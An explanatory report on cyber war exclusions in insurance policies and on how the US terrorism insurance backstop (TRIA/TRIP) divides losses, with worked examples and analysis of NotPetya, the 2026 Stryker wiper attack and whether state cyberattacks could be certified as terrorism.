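In the 2021 clauses, such as the original LMA5567, the "primary but not exclusive factor" in attributing an attack was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located had blamed another state. For a server in Texas, that meant the US government, including its intelligence agencies. Until the government made a statement, the insurer could rely on any objectively reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and it did not have to pay the customer during that time. If the government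 declined to name a state, could not do so or took an unreasonable length of time, the insurer had to prove from other evidence that a state was responsible. The clauses did not define an unreasonable length of time. The US government took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, so under these clauses a company with its factories offline might have waited that long for its first payment.

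The association removed this payment freeze in 2023 and stopped giving official statements priority. In the "A" version of each clause, the insurer and the customer consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence is available, which may include a government's attribution. Neither can decide the matter alone, so a court or arbitrator would have to settle a disagreement. The "B" versions leave out attribution, and syndicates that use them must explain to Lloyd's how they expect to handle it.

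The insurer still bears the burden of proof. The A versions state this expressly. For the B versions, it follows from the general rule that the judges applied in the Merck case, which Stibbe's *Reliance on war exclusion clause after cyberattack fails* also describes.

Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), from one of the largest cyber insurers, bases attribution first on the view of the impacted state's government, rather than that of the government where the computer was located. If a worm crippled Ukraine and also destroyed data in Texas, Munich Re's clause would give weight to a statement from the Ukrainian government, which has every reason to blame Russia quickly. The 2021 model clauses would instead give weight to a statement from the US government, which might prefer to say nothing for diplomatic reasons or to protect its intelligence sources.

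When governments don't say who was behind an attack, the customer benefits in principle, because the insurer must then prove without the best evidence that the exclusion applies. But the silence also delays the claim. Simmons & Simmons suggest that insurers may advance the immediate costs of responding to an attack while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim.

### Chubb's wording

Insurers outside Lloyd's do not have to follow the bulletin, and Simmons & Simmons report that many still use something close to NMA464, a war clause from before the Second World War. Chubb took a different approach in *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022), a policy for its European insurance company.

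Chubb's war exclusion depends on how governments respond to a state-sponsored attack. It applies if the attack leads a government to declare war or order the use of force against another state, if NATO uses force because of it, or if the UN Security Council authorises force or economic sanctions in response. These responses are easier to verify than major harm to a state's functioning, since governments usually announce them. Customers also have more protection against attacks by Russia or China, because those states can veto Security Council resolutions. NotPetya led to public condemnation but apparently no military response, so the exclusion would probably not have applied.

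Chubb deals with accumulation risk separately. Its policy excludes infrastructure failures and has lower limits for "widespread events", which include attacks through a software supplier and attacks that exploit a severe, previously unknown flaw. These categories depend on how an attack spreads, not who launched it, so Chubb could owe less for a worm like NotPetya without anyone having to prove that Russia was behind it.

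### Three attacks under LMA5567

The 2023 A version of LMA5567 is a good one to test because it is very common and includes an attribution paragraph. Each case assumes that the policy would cover the loss if no exclusion applied.

A state's military intelligence agency might release a destructive worm that shuts down banks and hospitals in a neighbouring country and then spreads to companies around the world. This is plainly a cyber operation if the insurer can prove who did it.

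If the two countries are not at war, the neighbour is an impacted state, and the clause excludes a company's losses on computers there. Losses on its computers in other countries stay covered, unless the worm also did major harm to the functioning or security of those countries. Merck suffered over 80 percent of its NotPetya losses in the United States, so a company with the same pattern of losses would have less than a fifth of its claim excluded.

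If the worm is part of a war, the company loses the whole claim, wherever its computers are. Russian and Ukrainian forces were already fighting in 2017, so an insurer with this clause would have had a good argument that NotPetya was part of a war. The judges in the Merck case saw no connection between NotPetya and any armed conflict, but they were interpreting a much older clause. Simmons & Simmons think an English court might well have disagreed with them.

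On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks after the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, hackers erased devices across the global network of Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. Mula explains in *Iran, Cyber War and Your Policy* that they took over administrator accounts for the software that managed the company's laptops and phones, and used its ordinary remote-wipe command. A group called Handala said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems in retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. Stryker does not appear to have had a cyber policy, according to Haynes Boone's *Repko in Healthcare Info Security* (2026), so the case is an example of a wiper attack on one company rather than a coverage dispute.

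An insurer would first have to prove that Iran directed or controlled the attack. Security researchers widely regard Handala as a front for Iran's intelligence ministry, but the US government had not formally attributed the attack by late March. The insurer would then have to show that the attack was part of the war, and Handala's statement would be strong evidence of that. If the insurer proved both, the clause would exclude the entire loss. Mula suggests that under some wordings a US hospital that depended on Stryker could argue that its own computers were outside the impacted state. That argument would not work under LMA5567, because the location exception does not apply to operations in a war.

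In peacetime, the same attack on Stryker would almost certainly stay covered. It stopped the company's manufacturing and shipping, and in at least one US state it took down a system that emergency crews use to transmit heart readings. The disruption was serious, but nowhere near enough to impair the functioning of the United States.

If a foreign intelligence service copies a company's files without disrupting its systems, the theft is a cyber operation, because the 2023 definition includes copying. In peacetime, the clause does not exclude the loss if the files are ordinary commercial secrets, because the theft disrupts no essential service and is not part of a war.

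The outcome is less clear if the files matter to national defence. An operation also creates an impacted state if it has a major detrimental impact on a state's "security or defence", even if it disrupts nothing. An insurer could use this wording to exclude the theft of a missile design, or of the weights of an AI model with important military uses. The location exception would not help a US company whose computers were in the United States. The insurer's argument seems plausible, but the insurer would have to show that the theft itself had done major harm, which could be hard before the consequences had appeared.

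Other clauses treat the same theft differently. LMA5564 excludes it whatever the files contain. Munich Re's definition of a cyber operation does not mention copying, so its cyber exclusions probably do not apply. In some AIG and Zurich wordings, the state-impairment exclusion does not apply when an attack affects only the insured company, which would protect that company even if the stolen files were vital to national defence.

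### Do the exclusions fit the problem?

Insurers argue that they cannot promise to pay for an event that could exhaust their capital. Allens makes this point about state-backed attacks, which could cause losses across an insurer's whole portfolio. In September 2026 the research arm of the reinsurer Swiss Re went further and described "extreme cyber accumulation" as a risk that by definition exceeds what the private sector can carry (Hinton 2026, in *Swiss Re*). That is true by definition only if "extreme" means too large for private insurers, which leaves open how large such losses could get. Still, it is reasonable for insurers to put some limit on these losses, because an insurer that goes bankrupt cannot pay its other customers either.

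Policyholders reply that cover becomes uncertain just when they need it most. The research firm Forrester argues in *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* that in the Iran conflict, the type of clause determines whether a company has insured its worst case or is in effect carrying that risk itself. Large companies buy cover in layers from different insurers, known as a "tower", so they often have several clauses. Marsh has found clients with five or more war exclusions in one tower, according to Araullo. The insurer of the first $10 million might pay while the insurer of the next $10 million refuses.

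Lockton is more reassuring and calls the exclusions "inherently difficult to invoke" because the insurer must prove both who was responsible and what the attack did. Customers may win most disputes, but an insurer with an arguable exclusion can delay payment and press for a settlement. Merck waited more than six years for its dispute to end.

Protecting capital is a good reason for insurers to limit their exposure to attacks that cause many claims at once, but state involvement is a poor measure of that risk. A criminal gang's worm could cause just as many claims as a state's, and the model clauses would not exclude it. They would exclude a wartime wiper attack on one company, even though a single claim, capped by the policy limit, is unlikely to threaten an insurer's capital. Chubb's limits for widespread events fit the capital argument better, although they also leave customers with less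 cover.

### Disputes in 2026

The Iran war has produced many arguments about these clauses but apparently no court ruling. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons described the wordings as largely untested and expected disputes. Attacks on small American water utilities revived the debate in August (Snape, 2026, *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*). The model clauses list utilities as essential services, but the loss of one town's water would hardly impair the functioning of the whole country. To deny such a claim, an insurer would probably have to argue that the attack was part of the war.

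Later that month, *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) examined a US indictment of 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Rosanes concludes that cyber policies should probably pay for the commercial break-ins described in the indictment, but that slow attribution and mismatched exclusions can stall claims. An indictment is useful evidence of attribution, but it can arrive late. The NotPetya indictment came more than three years after the attack.

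Some insurers also appear to be returning to the market that Lloyd's restricted, according to *Cyber war cover makes a comeback*, an August 2026 report in the trade magazine Intelligent Insurer. Companies without cyber war cover cannot rely on the federal terrorism programme to replace it. Snape notes in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that TRIA does not create cover for a risk that the private policy excludes.

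## How does the US terrorism insurance programme divide a loss?

Under TRIP, insurers bear the first part of a terrorism loss. Treasury pays most of the rest, then recovers some or all of this through surcharges. If the year's insured losses are below $58.7 billion, the law requires Treasury to recover 40 percent more than it paid. After most attacks, TRIP would therefore work more like an expensive loan than a subsidy. The programme has never paid a claim, because no Treasury Secretary has certified an act of terrorism under TRIA.

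### Why Congress stepped in

Before September 2001, US business insurance policies generally did not exclude terrorism, so insurers had to pay for the September 11 attacks. They lost about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the Treasury that helps run TRIP. Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that. After the attacks, insurers and reinsurers began to exclude terrorism, and cover for it became very hard to buy.

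Developers need terrorism cover to secure financing, so the exclusions threatened building projects. Congress found that the shortage "could seriously hamper ongoing and planned construction", drive up rents and hold back the wider economy. In November 2002 it passed TRIA as a temporary three-year measure to give private insurers time to rebuild their capacity and start pricing the risk again. It has since renewed the programme four times, most recently until the end of 2027.

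### What insurers have to offer

Insurers must offer terrorism cover with the policies they sell in eligible lines. These lines include fire, general liability, marine, aircraft and workers' compensation insurance, but not professional liability. Cyber policies count if the insurer writes them in an eligible line.

The terms and limits of the offer must "not differ materially" from those for other losses. If a policy pays up to $50 million for an accidental fire, the insurer must also offer up to $50 million for a fire that terrorists start. If the policy excludes radioactive contamination from any cause, the terrorism cover can exclude it too.

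TRIA does not set the price of terrorism coverage, although state regulators may limit what insurers charge. An insurer that does not want to cover a particular building against terrorism can refuse to insure the building at all, or charge so much for terrorism coverage that the customer turns it down. The broker Aon told Treasury that property insurers "can effectively price themselves out of having to provide the coverage".

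Customers can refuse the offer and then negotiate different terms. The main exception is workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work. State laws require these policies to cover terrorism, including nuclear and biological attacks, and the insurer cannot cap the total.

### How Treasury works out the payments

TRIP pays nothing until the Treasury Secretary certifies the event as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and it must generally cause damage within the United States. The people behind it must be trying to coerce the American public or influence the government. The losses must reach $5 million. If the act is part of a war that Congress has declared, only workers' compensation losses can qualify. A state-sponsored cyberattack could fail to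 meet several of these conditions.

Insured losses from certified acts must then total at least $200 million across the industry in a calendar year. Below this trigger, insurers receive no federal payment, however large any one insurer's losses are.

Once losses exceed the trigger, each insurer first bears a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines. Treasury treats an insurance group as one insurer when calculating the deductible. It then pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent.

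Loss sharing ends when insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, counting payments by both insurers and Treasury. Above that cap, neither Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible has to pay. The Treasury Secretary decides how to ration the available money, and policyholders bear the rest of the loss. Modelled losses from nuclear and biological attacks are as high as $625 billion, so the cap could leave most of such a loss unpaid.

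In the last step, recoupment, Treasury adds a surcharge to every policy in the eligible lines, including those of customers who refused terrorism cover and of insurers that received no federal money. The amount it must recover depends on the industry retention amount, which Treasury calls the IMARA. This is the three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles, and it is $58.7 billion for 2026.

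Write L for the year's total insured losses, U for the part that insurers bear themselves, and R for the industry retention amount. The sum that Treasury must recoup is

min(L, R) − U

or zero if U is larger than R. When total losses are below R, this equals everything Treasury paid. Treasury has to collect 140 percent of the sum by deadlines set in the law. If it paid out more than the mandatory sum, it may choose to recoup the difference as well, through surcharges of at most 3 percent of premiums a year.

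### The same loss for two insurers

Suppose an attack causes $700 million of insured losses, and a single insurer covers all of it. The table compares an insurer that had $1 billion of eligible premiums the year before with a captive insurer that had $20 million. (A captive insurer is an insurance company owned by the business whose risks it insures.)

| | Insurer with $1 billion of premiums | Captive with $20 million of premiums |
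|---|---|---|
| Deductible | $200 million | $4 million |
| Loss above the deductible | $500 million | $696 million |
| Treasury's 80 percent | $400 million | $556.8 million |
| Insurer's 20 percent | $100 million | $139.2 million |
| Insurer's total cost | $300 million | $143.2 million |
| Surcharges that Treasury must collect | $560 million | $779.5 million |

The larger insurer bears $300 million and Treasury pays $400 million. Treasury then recoups $560 million, $160 million more than it paid, through a surcharge on eligible policies nationwide. Eligible premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so if Treasury collected the money in one year, a business that pays $10,000 for its policies would owe a surcharge of about $17.

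The captive bears less than half as much for the same loss because its deductible is so low. It still has to pay $143.2 million, about seven times its yearly premiums. Only about 11 percent of the captives that reported to Treasury for 2025 had bought reinsurance for certified terrorism, so in many cases the parent company would presumably have to supply the money.

The trigger can leave a small insurer paying more for a smaller loss than for a larger one. If the captive lost $190 million and no other insurer had losses, it would bear the whole amount. If it lost $210 million, Treasury would pay $164.8 million and the captive would bear $45.2 million. The Federal Insurance Office found that a significant number of small insurers could suffer losses above their deductibles but below the trigger, with no reinsurance to cover them.

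A 2025 Treasury exercise shows how much the deductible matters. Treasury asked insurers, except small ones, to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack in Newark, New Jersey. The estimated losses came to about $1.5 billion, of which captives covered 27 percent. Treasury would have paid $281 million, $276 million of it to captives. The large domestic insurers would have received nothing because their losses did not exceed their deductibles.

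The 2026 exercise used a much more expensive scenario, an attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, that also disrupted cloud services. Treasury would have paid about $4.8 billion of the $14.6 billion total. Captives would have received almost half of the federal money, although they collect only about 5 percent of eligible premiums. In both exercises, Treasury would have had to recoup 140 percent of what it paid.

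Some commenters have questioned whether captives bear a fair share of the risk. Captive owners reply that they insure more property in dangerous places, where other cover is scarce. The Federal Insurance Office confirms that captives write proportionally more cover in big cities, but attributes the high payments to captives mainly to their low deductibles. The table above supports that explanation, since Treasury paid the captive $156.8 million more than the other insurer for the same loss.

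### An $80 billion attack

Suppose an attack causes $80 billion of insured losses, and the affected insurers had $150 billion of eligible premiums. If every insurer's loss exceeds its deductible, the insurers first pay $30 billion in deductibles, or 20% of those premiums. Treasury pays $40 billion of the remaining $50 billion and the insurers pay $10 billion, so each side initially bears half of the total. Recoupment of Treasury's payments becomes partly optional when losses exceed the industry retention amount.

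The insurers' $40 billion is $18.7 billion short of the retention amount. Treasury must recoup 140 percent of that shortfall, or $26.2 billion, which is about 8 percent of a year's eligible premiums. It may also recoup the other $21.3 billion it paid. Surcharges of 3 percent would bring in about $9.8 billion a year, so recovering that $21.3 billion would take a little over two years. If Treasury chose not to recover it, taxpayers would bear a net cost of $13.8 billion.

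If the same $80 billion loss were instead spread across all insurers in proportion to their premiums, they would bear $65.4 billion in deductibles and Treasury would pay only $11.7 billion. Treasury would not have to recoup any of this, because the insurers would already have borne more than $58.7 billion. A computer worm that struck businesses nationwide might produce a loss closer to this even spread, while a bomb in one city would probably produce a more concentrated one.

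### Has the programme worked?

Many businesses buy terrorism cover. About 27 percent of policies included it in 2003, roughly 60 percent in 2006, and 76 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure excludes workers' compensation, where every policy includes terrorism cover.

Counting policies overstates take-up, because most policies are small. Policies with terrorism cover accounted for 56 percent of premiums in 2025. Take-up measured by the maximum that property policies would pay was 41 percent, down from 51 percent the year before. The Federal Insurance Office cannot tell whether the drop reflects general insurance market conditions or customers' decisions. A fall of ten percentage points is large for a programme whose main purpose is to keep cover widely available, though one year's data may not mean much.

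Price does not seem to be the obstacle for most customers. When insurers charge separately for terrorism cover, the charge averages 2 to 3 percent of the total premium, and about 31 percent of policies, measured by premium, include the cover at no extra cost. In 2025, policies that cover only terrorism cost $554 per $1 million of cover, compared with $27 when terrorism was part of a broader policy. Owners of likely targets tend to buy the terrorism-only policies.

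Aon credits TRIP with an 80 percent fall in the price of terrorism cover for property. The programme probably caused some of that fall, but its share is hard to determine because the United States has also gone more than two decades without another attack on the scale of September 11, which by itself would have lowered prices.

The better evidence comes from periods when the programme was close to expiring. A coalition of policyholders told Treasury that its members received policies at those times with "springing exclusions", which would have cancelled their terrorism cover if TRIA lapsed. Insurers would probably not have written these clauses if they were willing to carry the risk alone.

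Congress has moved much of the risk back to the private sector through successive renewals of the programme, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a GAO statement to a House subcommittee. The deductible has risen from 7 percent of premiums in 2003 to 20 percent now, and insurers' share of losses above the deductible has risen from 15 percent in 2014 to 20 percent. The 2019 renewal did not change the rules, but federal exposure has kept shrinking because deductibles grow with premiums. The same growth raised the retention amount from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026.

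GAO found that the retention amount affects the cost to taxpayers more than the other rules do. In 2014 it modelled a $50 billion loss, roughly the cost of September 11 in 2013 dollars. Taxpayers would have borne about $23 billion after mandatory recoupment. Raising the retention amount from $27.5 billion to $35 billion would have cut that to $15 billion. To get a similar cut from the deductible, it would have had to rise from 20 percent to more than 35 percent. Increasing insurers' share above the deductible made no difference, because each extra dollar insurers paid reduced the amount Treasury recouped by a dollar.

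Under the 2026 rules, the same $50 billion loss would be below the retention amount, and Treasury would have to recover everything it paid, plus 40 percent. Losses from September 11, at $59 billion in 2024 dollars, would be almost exactly at that amount. In most cases, then, taxpayers would only advance the money. This still helps insurers that must pay thousands of claims at once, and it moves much of the cost from those insurers to commercial policyholders in general.

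The available evidence therefore suggests that TRIP helps keep terrorism cover on sale, but there is little evidence of how well it would pay out after an attack. In its exercises, Treasury assumes that the Secretary certifies the attack. After a real attack, insurers would have to wait for that decision to know whether they could recover 80 percent of their losses above the deductible. Treasury has also never had to collect the surcharges or ration payments at the cap.

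### Does the government give its promise away?

From 2003 to 2025, non-captive insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums, and captives earned another $13.1 billion. An obvious criticism is that private insurers keep the premiums in years without major attacks, while the government charges nothing in advance for covering the largest losses.

Insurers also keep much of the risk. Their deductibles, based on 2025 premiums and excluding captives, total about $62 billion. Attacks that used up all of these deductibles in one year would cost insurers nearly as much as they had earned from terrorism cover over 23 years, before expenses.

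TRIP collects its fee after a loss. Naamane mentions an up-front premium and recoupment from the industry as two possible ways to protect taxpayers, and at 140 percent, recoupment can leave the government with a profit. But the surcharges fall on all policyholders, including those without terrorism cover, so a bakery that declined it would still help to repay the losses of an office tower that had it.

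The criticism is strongest for losses above the retention amount, because Treasury need not recover all of that money, and a private reinsurer would charge for that cover. It may not cost the government much, though. If the concentrated $80 billion attack happened once a century and Treasury recouped only what it had to, the expected cost would be about $140 million a year, compared with the roughly $4 billion that insurers other than captives earned in terrorism premiums in 2025. Once a century is only a guess, and a reinsurer would charge much more than the expected cost to pay for its capital.

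### The renewal bills of 2026

Both chambers of Congress have voted to extend TRIP by seven years, to the end of 2034. The House passed H.R. 7128 in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15, according to Recamara's *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (2026). The Senate passed S. 4395 by unanimous consent on 28 September, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. The bills differ, so the chambers have to agree on one text.

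The main known difference between the House and Senate bills is in the deadlines for certification. The House bill would tighten them, according to Recamara's *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization* (2026), while the Senate bill, as introduced, changes only the expiry date. Tighter deadlines seem worthwhile, since a long wait for a decision would leave insurers unsure how much of their losses they could recover.

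The House and Senate bills may differ in another way. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the chambers "differ on key thresholds". That is hard to reconcile with the Federal Insurance Office's description in June, in which neither bill changed the rules for sharing losses. Either a later amendment changed one of the figures, or the phrase refers to certification.

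Trade groups pressed Congress to settle its differences over TRIA before the end of the year, according to Recamara's *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. If the chambers do not agree before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

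TRIP would continue until 31 December 2027, but a delay could affect customers before then. A one-year policy that starts in March 2027 runs two months past the expiry date. The insurers' trade group APCIA has told Treasury that, without a renewal, insurers will begin to exclude terrorism from policies that start after 1 January 2027.

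## Could a state-sponsored cyberattack be certified as terrorism?

TRIA allows a state-sponsored cyberattack to be certified as terrorism, but few are likely to qualify. The attackers must be trying to coerce the American public or government, and states usually hack to spy, to steal or to hurt an enemy other than the United States. Certification also would not help a company whose policy validly excludes the attack, because TRIP reimburses only what private insurers pay.

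### The definition, part by part

Title I of the U.S. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, as later amended, defines which attacks can be certified as terrorism. The Treasury Secretary must personally decide whether to certify an attack, and no court can review that decision. An insurer therefore cannot appeal if the Secretary refuses to certify an attack that seems to meet every condition.

The act must be violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure. Malware that shuts down a hospital or starts a fire in a steel mill is plainly dangerous. Naamane gives a data breach and a flood of traffic that knocks a system offline as examples of attacks that are harder to fit, because they may not endanger anybody or anything. An attack that erases data falls between these cases, because TRIA does not say whether data is property.

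The act must also have caused damage within the United States, with exceptions for some aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions. For insurers to claim their money, each insured loss must also occur in the United States. If a worm wipes an American company's servers in Texas and Ireland, the Irish losses do not count. It is less clear what happens if the Irish servers fail and a factory in Ohio has to stop work. In *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program; Updated Regulations* (2020), the U.S. Treasury asked the public whether cyber events abroad could cause "damage within the United States", and whether other countries' terrorism schemes might pay for the same losses. Its final rule the next year left these questions open. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) thinks TRIA should cover damage in the United States from a foreign event.

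"An individual or individuals" must also have committed the act. Military hackers are individuals, and US prosecutors charged six of them over NotPetya. The Academy reads TRIA as requiring a public finding that "nongovernmental terrorists" were responsible, which would rule out any attack by a state's own officers, but the word "nongovernmental" does not appear in the definition.

The history of the clause also favours the wider reading. In 2002 the U.S. Congress required the individuals to be "acting on behalf of any foreign person or foreign interest", which fits a foreign intelligence officer well. Congress deleted those words in 2007 so that the Secretary could also certify attacks by domestic terrorists, and the deletion cannot have disqualified anyone who already met the condition. The Academy may still be right about how a Secretary would behave, because the definition is partly circular.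 The Secretary must certify the event "to be an act of terrorism" as well as find that it meets the other conditions, and many people would not call sabotage by a foreign army terrorism.

The individuals must have acted as part of an effort to coerce the American population, or to influence the US government by coercion. This is probably the hardest condition for a state-sponsored attack to meet. Spying that is meant to stay hidden doesn't coerce anyone, and Naamane notes that many ransomware gangs only want money. A state that shut down a pipeline and demanded an end to sanctions would easily meet this condition.

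To be certified, an attack must cause more than $5 million in losses under property and casualty policies. That is a low threshold for an attack on many companies. According to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, H.R. 7128, the House bill to renew TRIP, would raise it to $10 million in 2029. The House and Senate bills reportedly differ on some thresholds, and this may be one of them.

Finally, the act must not be part of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation. Congress last declared war in 1942, so this condition excludes very little. The insurers' model clauses also exclude losses from undeclared wars, so an attack could qualify as terrorism under TRIA but still be excluded by the victim's policy.

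### Which cyber policies are in the programme?

TRIA excludes professional liability insurance, which pays when a customer sues a firm over mistakes in its work. Insurers often wrote cyber cover in that form, so it was unclear how much of it TRIP included. State regulators then created a "Cyber Liability" category within a broader line of insurance that was generally eligible. U.S. Treasury's *Guidance Concerning Stand-alone Cyber Liability Insurance Policies* (2016) confirmed that TRIP applied to policies in the new category, so insurers had to offer terrorism cover with them. Treasury made this a regulation in a Federal Register rule (2021), and none of the commenters objected.

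Eligibility therefore depends on how the insurer reports a policy to state regulators. Two companies could suffer identical losses in a certified attack, and only one of their insurers might be able to claim federal money.

The Federal Insurance Office found that 11 percent of the US cyber market was outside the eligible lines, and thinks this is probably an underestimate. The excluded policies may matter more than their market share because technology companies often buy a single policy combining professional liability with cover for failures of their technology. The Academy warns that these companies may present the largest accumulation of losses in a cyber catastrophe. If thousands of customers sued a cloud provider after an attack, TRIP would not reimburse claims under the provider's professional liability policy, even if the Secretary had certified the attack.

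Eligible cyber premiums came to $5.7 billion in 2025, most of it for policies that include terrorism cover. Take-up of this cover is higher for cyber than across all eligible lines. Its price has also fallen, from 7 percent of the price of a stand-alone cyber policy in 2023 to 3 percent in 2025.

### Why a war exclusion also removes the federal money

TRIP pays insurers, and only for losses they have covered. Treasury explained in its 2020 proposal that "covered" means paid by insurers, and that policyholders cannot claim from Treasury directly. If a war exclusion validly removes a $50 million loss from coverage, the insurer pays nothing and has no loss to claim from TRIP. The policyholder bears the full loss, whether or not the Secretary certifies the attack.

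Exclusions can also stop other insurers from receiving federal money. Under the 2021 rule, losses that fall on policyholders because of exclusions or deductibles count towards the $5 million needed for certification but not towards the $200 million trigger for federal payments. If an attack caused $1 billion of losses to companies with eligible cyber policies, and war exclusions excluded $850 million of that, the Secretary could certify the attack, but Treasury would pay nothing because insurers would owe only $150 million.

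The effect of certification on a particular claim depends on the policy:

| The customer's policy | Secretary certifies the attack | Secretary does not certify it |
|---|---|---|
| A valid war exclusion applies | The customer bears the loss | The customer bears the loss |
| No war exclusion applies, and the policy includes terrorism cover | The insurer pays, and Treasury may reimburse part of it | The insurer pays, with no federal help |
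| No war exclusion applies, but the customer declined terrorism cover | The customer usually bears the loss | The insurer pays, with no federal help |

Certification can leave customers who declined terrorism cover worse off. Their policies typically exclude certified acts of terrorism, so the Secretary's decision could defeat a claim the insurer would otherwise have had to pay. Treasury said in the 2021 rule that the Secretary may consider how many customers have terrorism cover before deciding whether to certify an act.

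Certification could even help an insurer prove that a war exclusion applies. Newer war exclusions require the insurer to show that a state was behind the attack. The Secretary might certify an attack without naming a state, but would find it hard to explain why the attackers were trying to coerce the United States without saying whom they worked for. An insurer could then use that explanation as evidence against its policyholder.

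### Does the duty to offer terrorism cover limit these exclusions?

Insurers must offer terrorism cover on terms that do not differ materially from those for other losses. A customer might argue that a war exclusion breaks this rule, because the policy pays if criminals wipe a company's computers but not if a foreign intelligence agency does.

The insurer would reply that the exclusion applies to state operations in general, including many that the Secretary could never certify because they don't involve coercing Americans. On that view, the exclusion is as acceptable as one for radioactive contamination from any cause.

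The insurer's argument seems stronger for the common model clauses, which do not mention coercion. The customer would have a better case against a clause that excluded only state attacks meant to intimidate the American public, because that clause would effectively be a terrorism exclusion. The 2021 rule does not address war exclusions, and no court appears to have decided the question.

An insurer could write a policy whose war exclusion stops applying once the Secretary certifies an attack. This would restore the private cover and the possibility of federal reimbursement. But Treasury might examine such a policy closely, since it warned in its 2021 rule of "significant scrutiny" for policies that treat acts of terrorism specially to increase federal payments.

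### Attribution may come too late

The Academy expects great uncertainty about TRIA after a major cyberattack, because it may take a long time to trace the attack and determine whether the attackers worked for a government. It wants a separate standard for cyberattacks that does not require identifying the attackers. Congress would probably have to change TRIA's definition of terrorism, which does not require the attackers' identity but does depend on their motive. Motive is hard to establish when nobody knows who the attackers are. The main exception is when a group claims responsibility and gives its reasons.

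Deadlines could make certification less likely. Under H.R. 7128, as Hermann describes it, Treasury would have to announce within 30 days of an event that it was considering certification, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 90 days. That would give the Secretary about four months, but the US government took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. A Secretary who had to decide without an attribution would probably refuse to certify the attack.

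An advisory committee suggested letting outside parties petition Treasury to begin a review. Treasury asked for comments on the idea in 2020 but did not include it in the 2021 rule. A petition could stop officials from ignoring an event, though it would not help them identify who was responsible.

### NotPetya and Stryker

NotPetya and the March 2026 attack on the medical equipment maker Stryker give different results under the definition:

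| Condition | NotPetya | Stryker |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or dangerous act | Yes. It stopped factories and destroyed data | Probably. It reportedly disrupted emergency care |
| Damage within the United States | Yes | Yes, along with disruption abroad |
| Committed by individuals | Yes. Prosecutors charged six Russian officers | Probably. Officials linked the hackers to Iran's intelligence ministry |
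| Effort to coerce Americans or their government | Probably not. Ukraine was the target | Arguable |
| More than $5 million of losses under eligible policies | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| Not part of a war declared by Congress | Yes | Apparently yes |

NotPetya caused far more damage, but the case for certifying it is weaker. Certification requires a motive to coerce, however large the damage, and there is little sign that Russia wanted to force the United States to do anything.

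Attribution was quick in Stryker's case. On the day of the attack, no cybersecurity agency had confirmed that Iranians were responsible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). Eight days later, the US government seized four web domains linked to Handala, the group that had claimed the attack. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that officials described Handala as a public persona of a hacking unit in Iran's intelligence ministry. The court filings confirmed Handala's responsibility for the attack, according to The National (2026). This attribution was less formal than the White House statement on NotPetya, which may be why some accounts still treated the attack as unattributed later that month.

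The attack probably meets the condition about danger. According to Rafati's *FBI Seizes MOIS Leak Sites After Handala Attack Hit Hospitals*, prosecutors said it had disrupted emergency medical care in Maryland hospitals. Stryker reported no sign of malware, but TRIA's condition concerns the danger an act creates, not the attackers' tools. Stryker also sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, according to Irish news reports cited in Krebs on Security's *Iran-Backed Hackers Claim Wiper Attack on Medtech Firm Stryker* (2026), but the cost of that disruption abroad would not be an insured loss under TRIA.

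Coercion is harder to judge. Handala called the attack retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. A government that punishes a past act may also be trying to influence future conduct, which would be coercion. The Justice Department said Iran's intelligence ministry had used the seized sites for psychological operations, including claiming credit for hacks. This publicity suggests Iran wanted to frighten people as well as damage a company. The Secretary could make a reasonable case for or against certifying the attack.

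The decision might have had no financial effect anyway. Stryker does not appear to have had a cyber policy, so eligible losses may not have reached $5 million, and there is no evidence that insurers owed anything close to the $200 million trigger. Whooley (2026) reports in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* that by 10 April the company had restored its systems and expected no material effect on its forecasts for the year.

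### Treasury's Ashburn scenario

Treasury's 2026 scenario of a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, shows what TRIP might pay if certification were not in doubt. Of the $14.6 billion of insured losses, $12.9 billion were cyber losses. Property damage and injuries to workers accounted for only about $1.6 billion. (The separate categories add up to slightly less than the reported total.)

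The insurers would have borne about $5.6 billion after private reinsurance. Reinsurers would have paid $4.1 billion and Treasury about $4.8 billion. Treasury would have fully recouped its share through about $6.8 billion of surcharges.

The exercise leaves out small insurers, whose losses Treasury did not expect to change the total much. It also leaves out liability claims, such as lawsuits against the data centres' operators, because insurers find these hard to predict. More importantly, it assumes that the Secretary certifies the attack. That is reasonable if terrorists physically attack buildings in Virginia, but much less so if a foreign agency disrupts the same cloud services from abroad.

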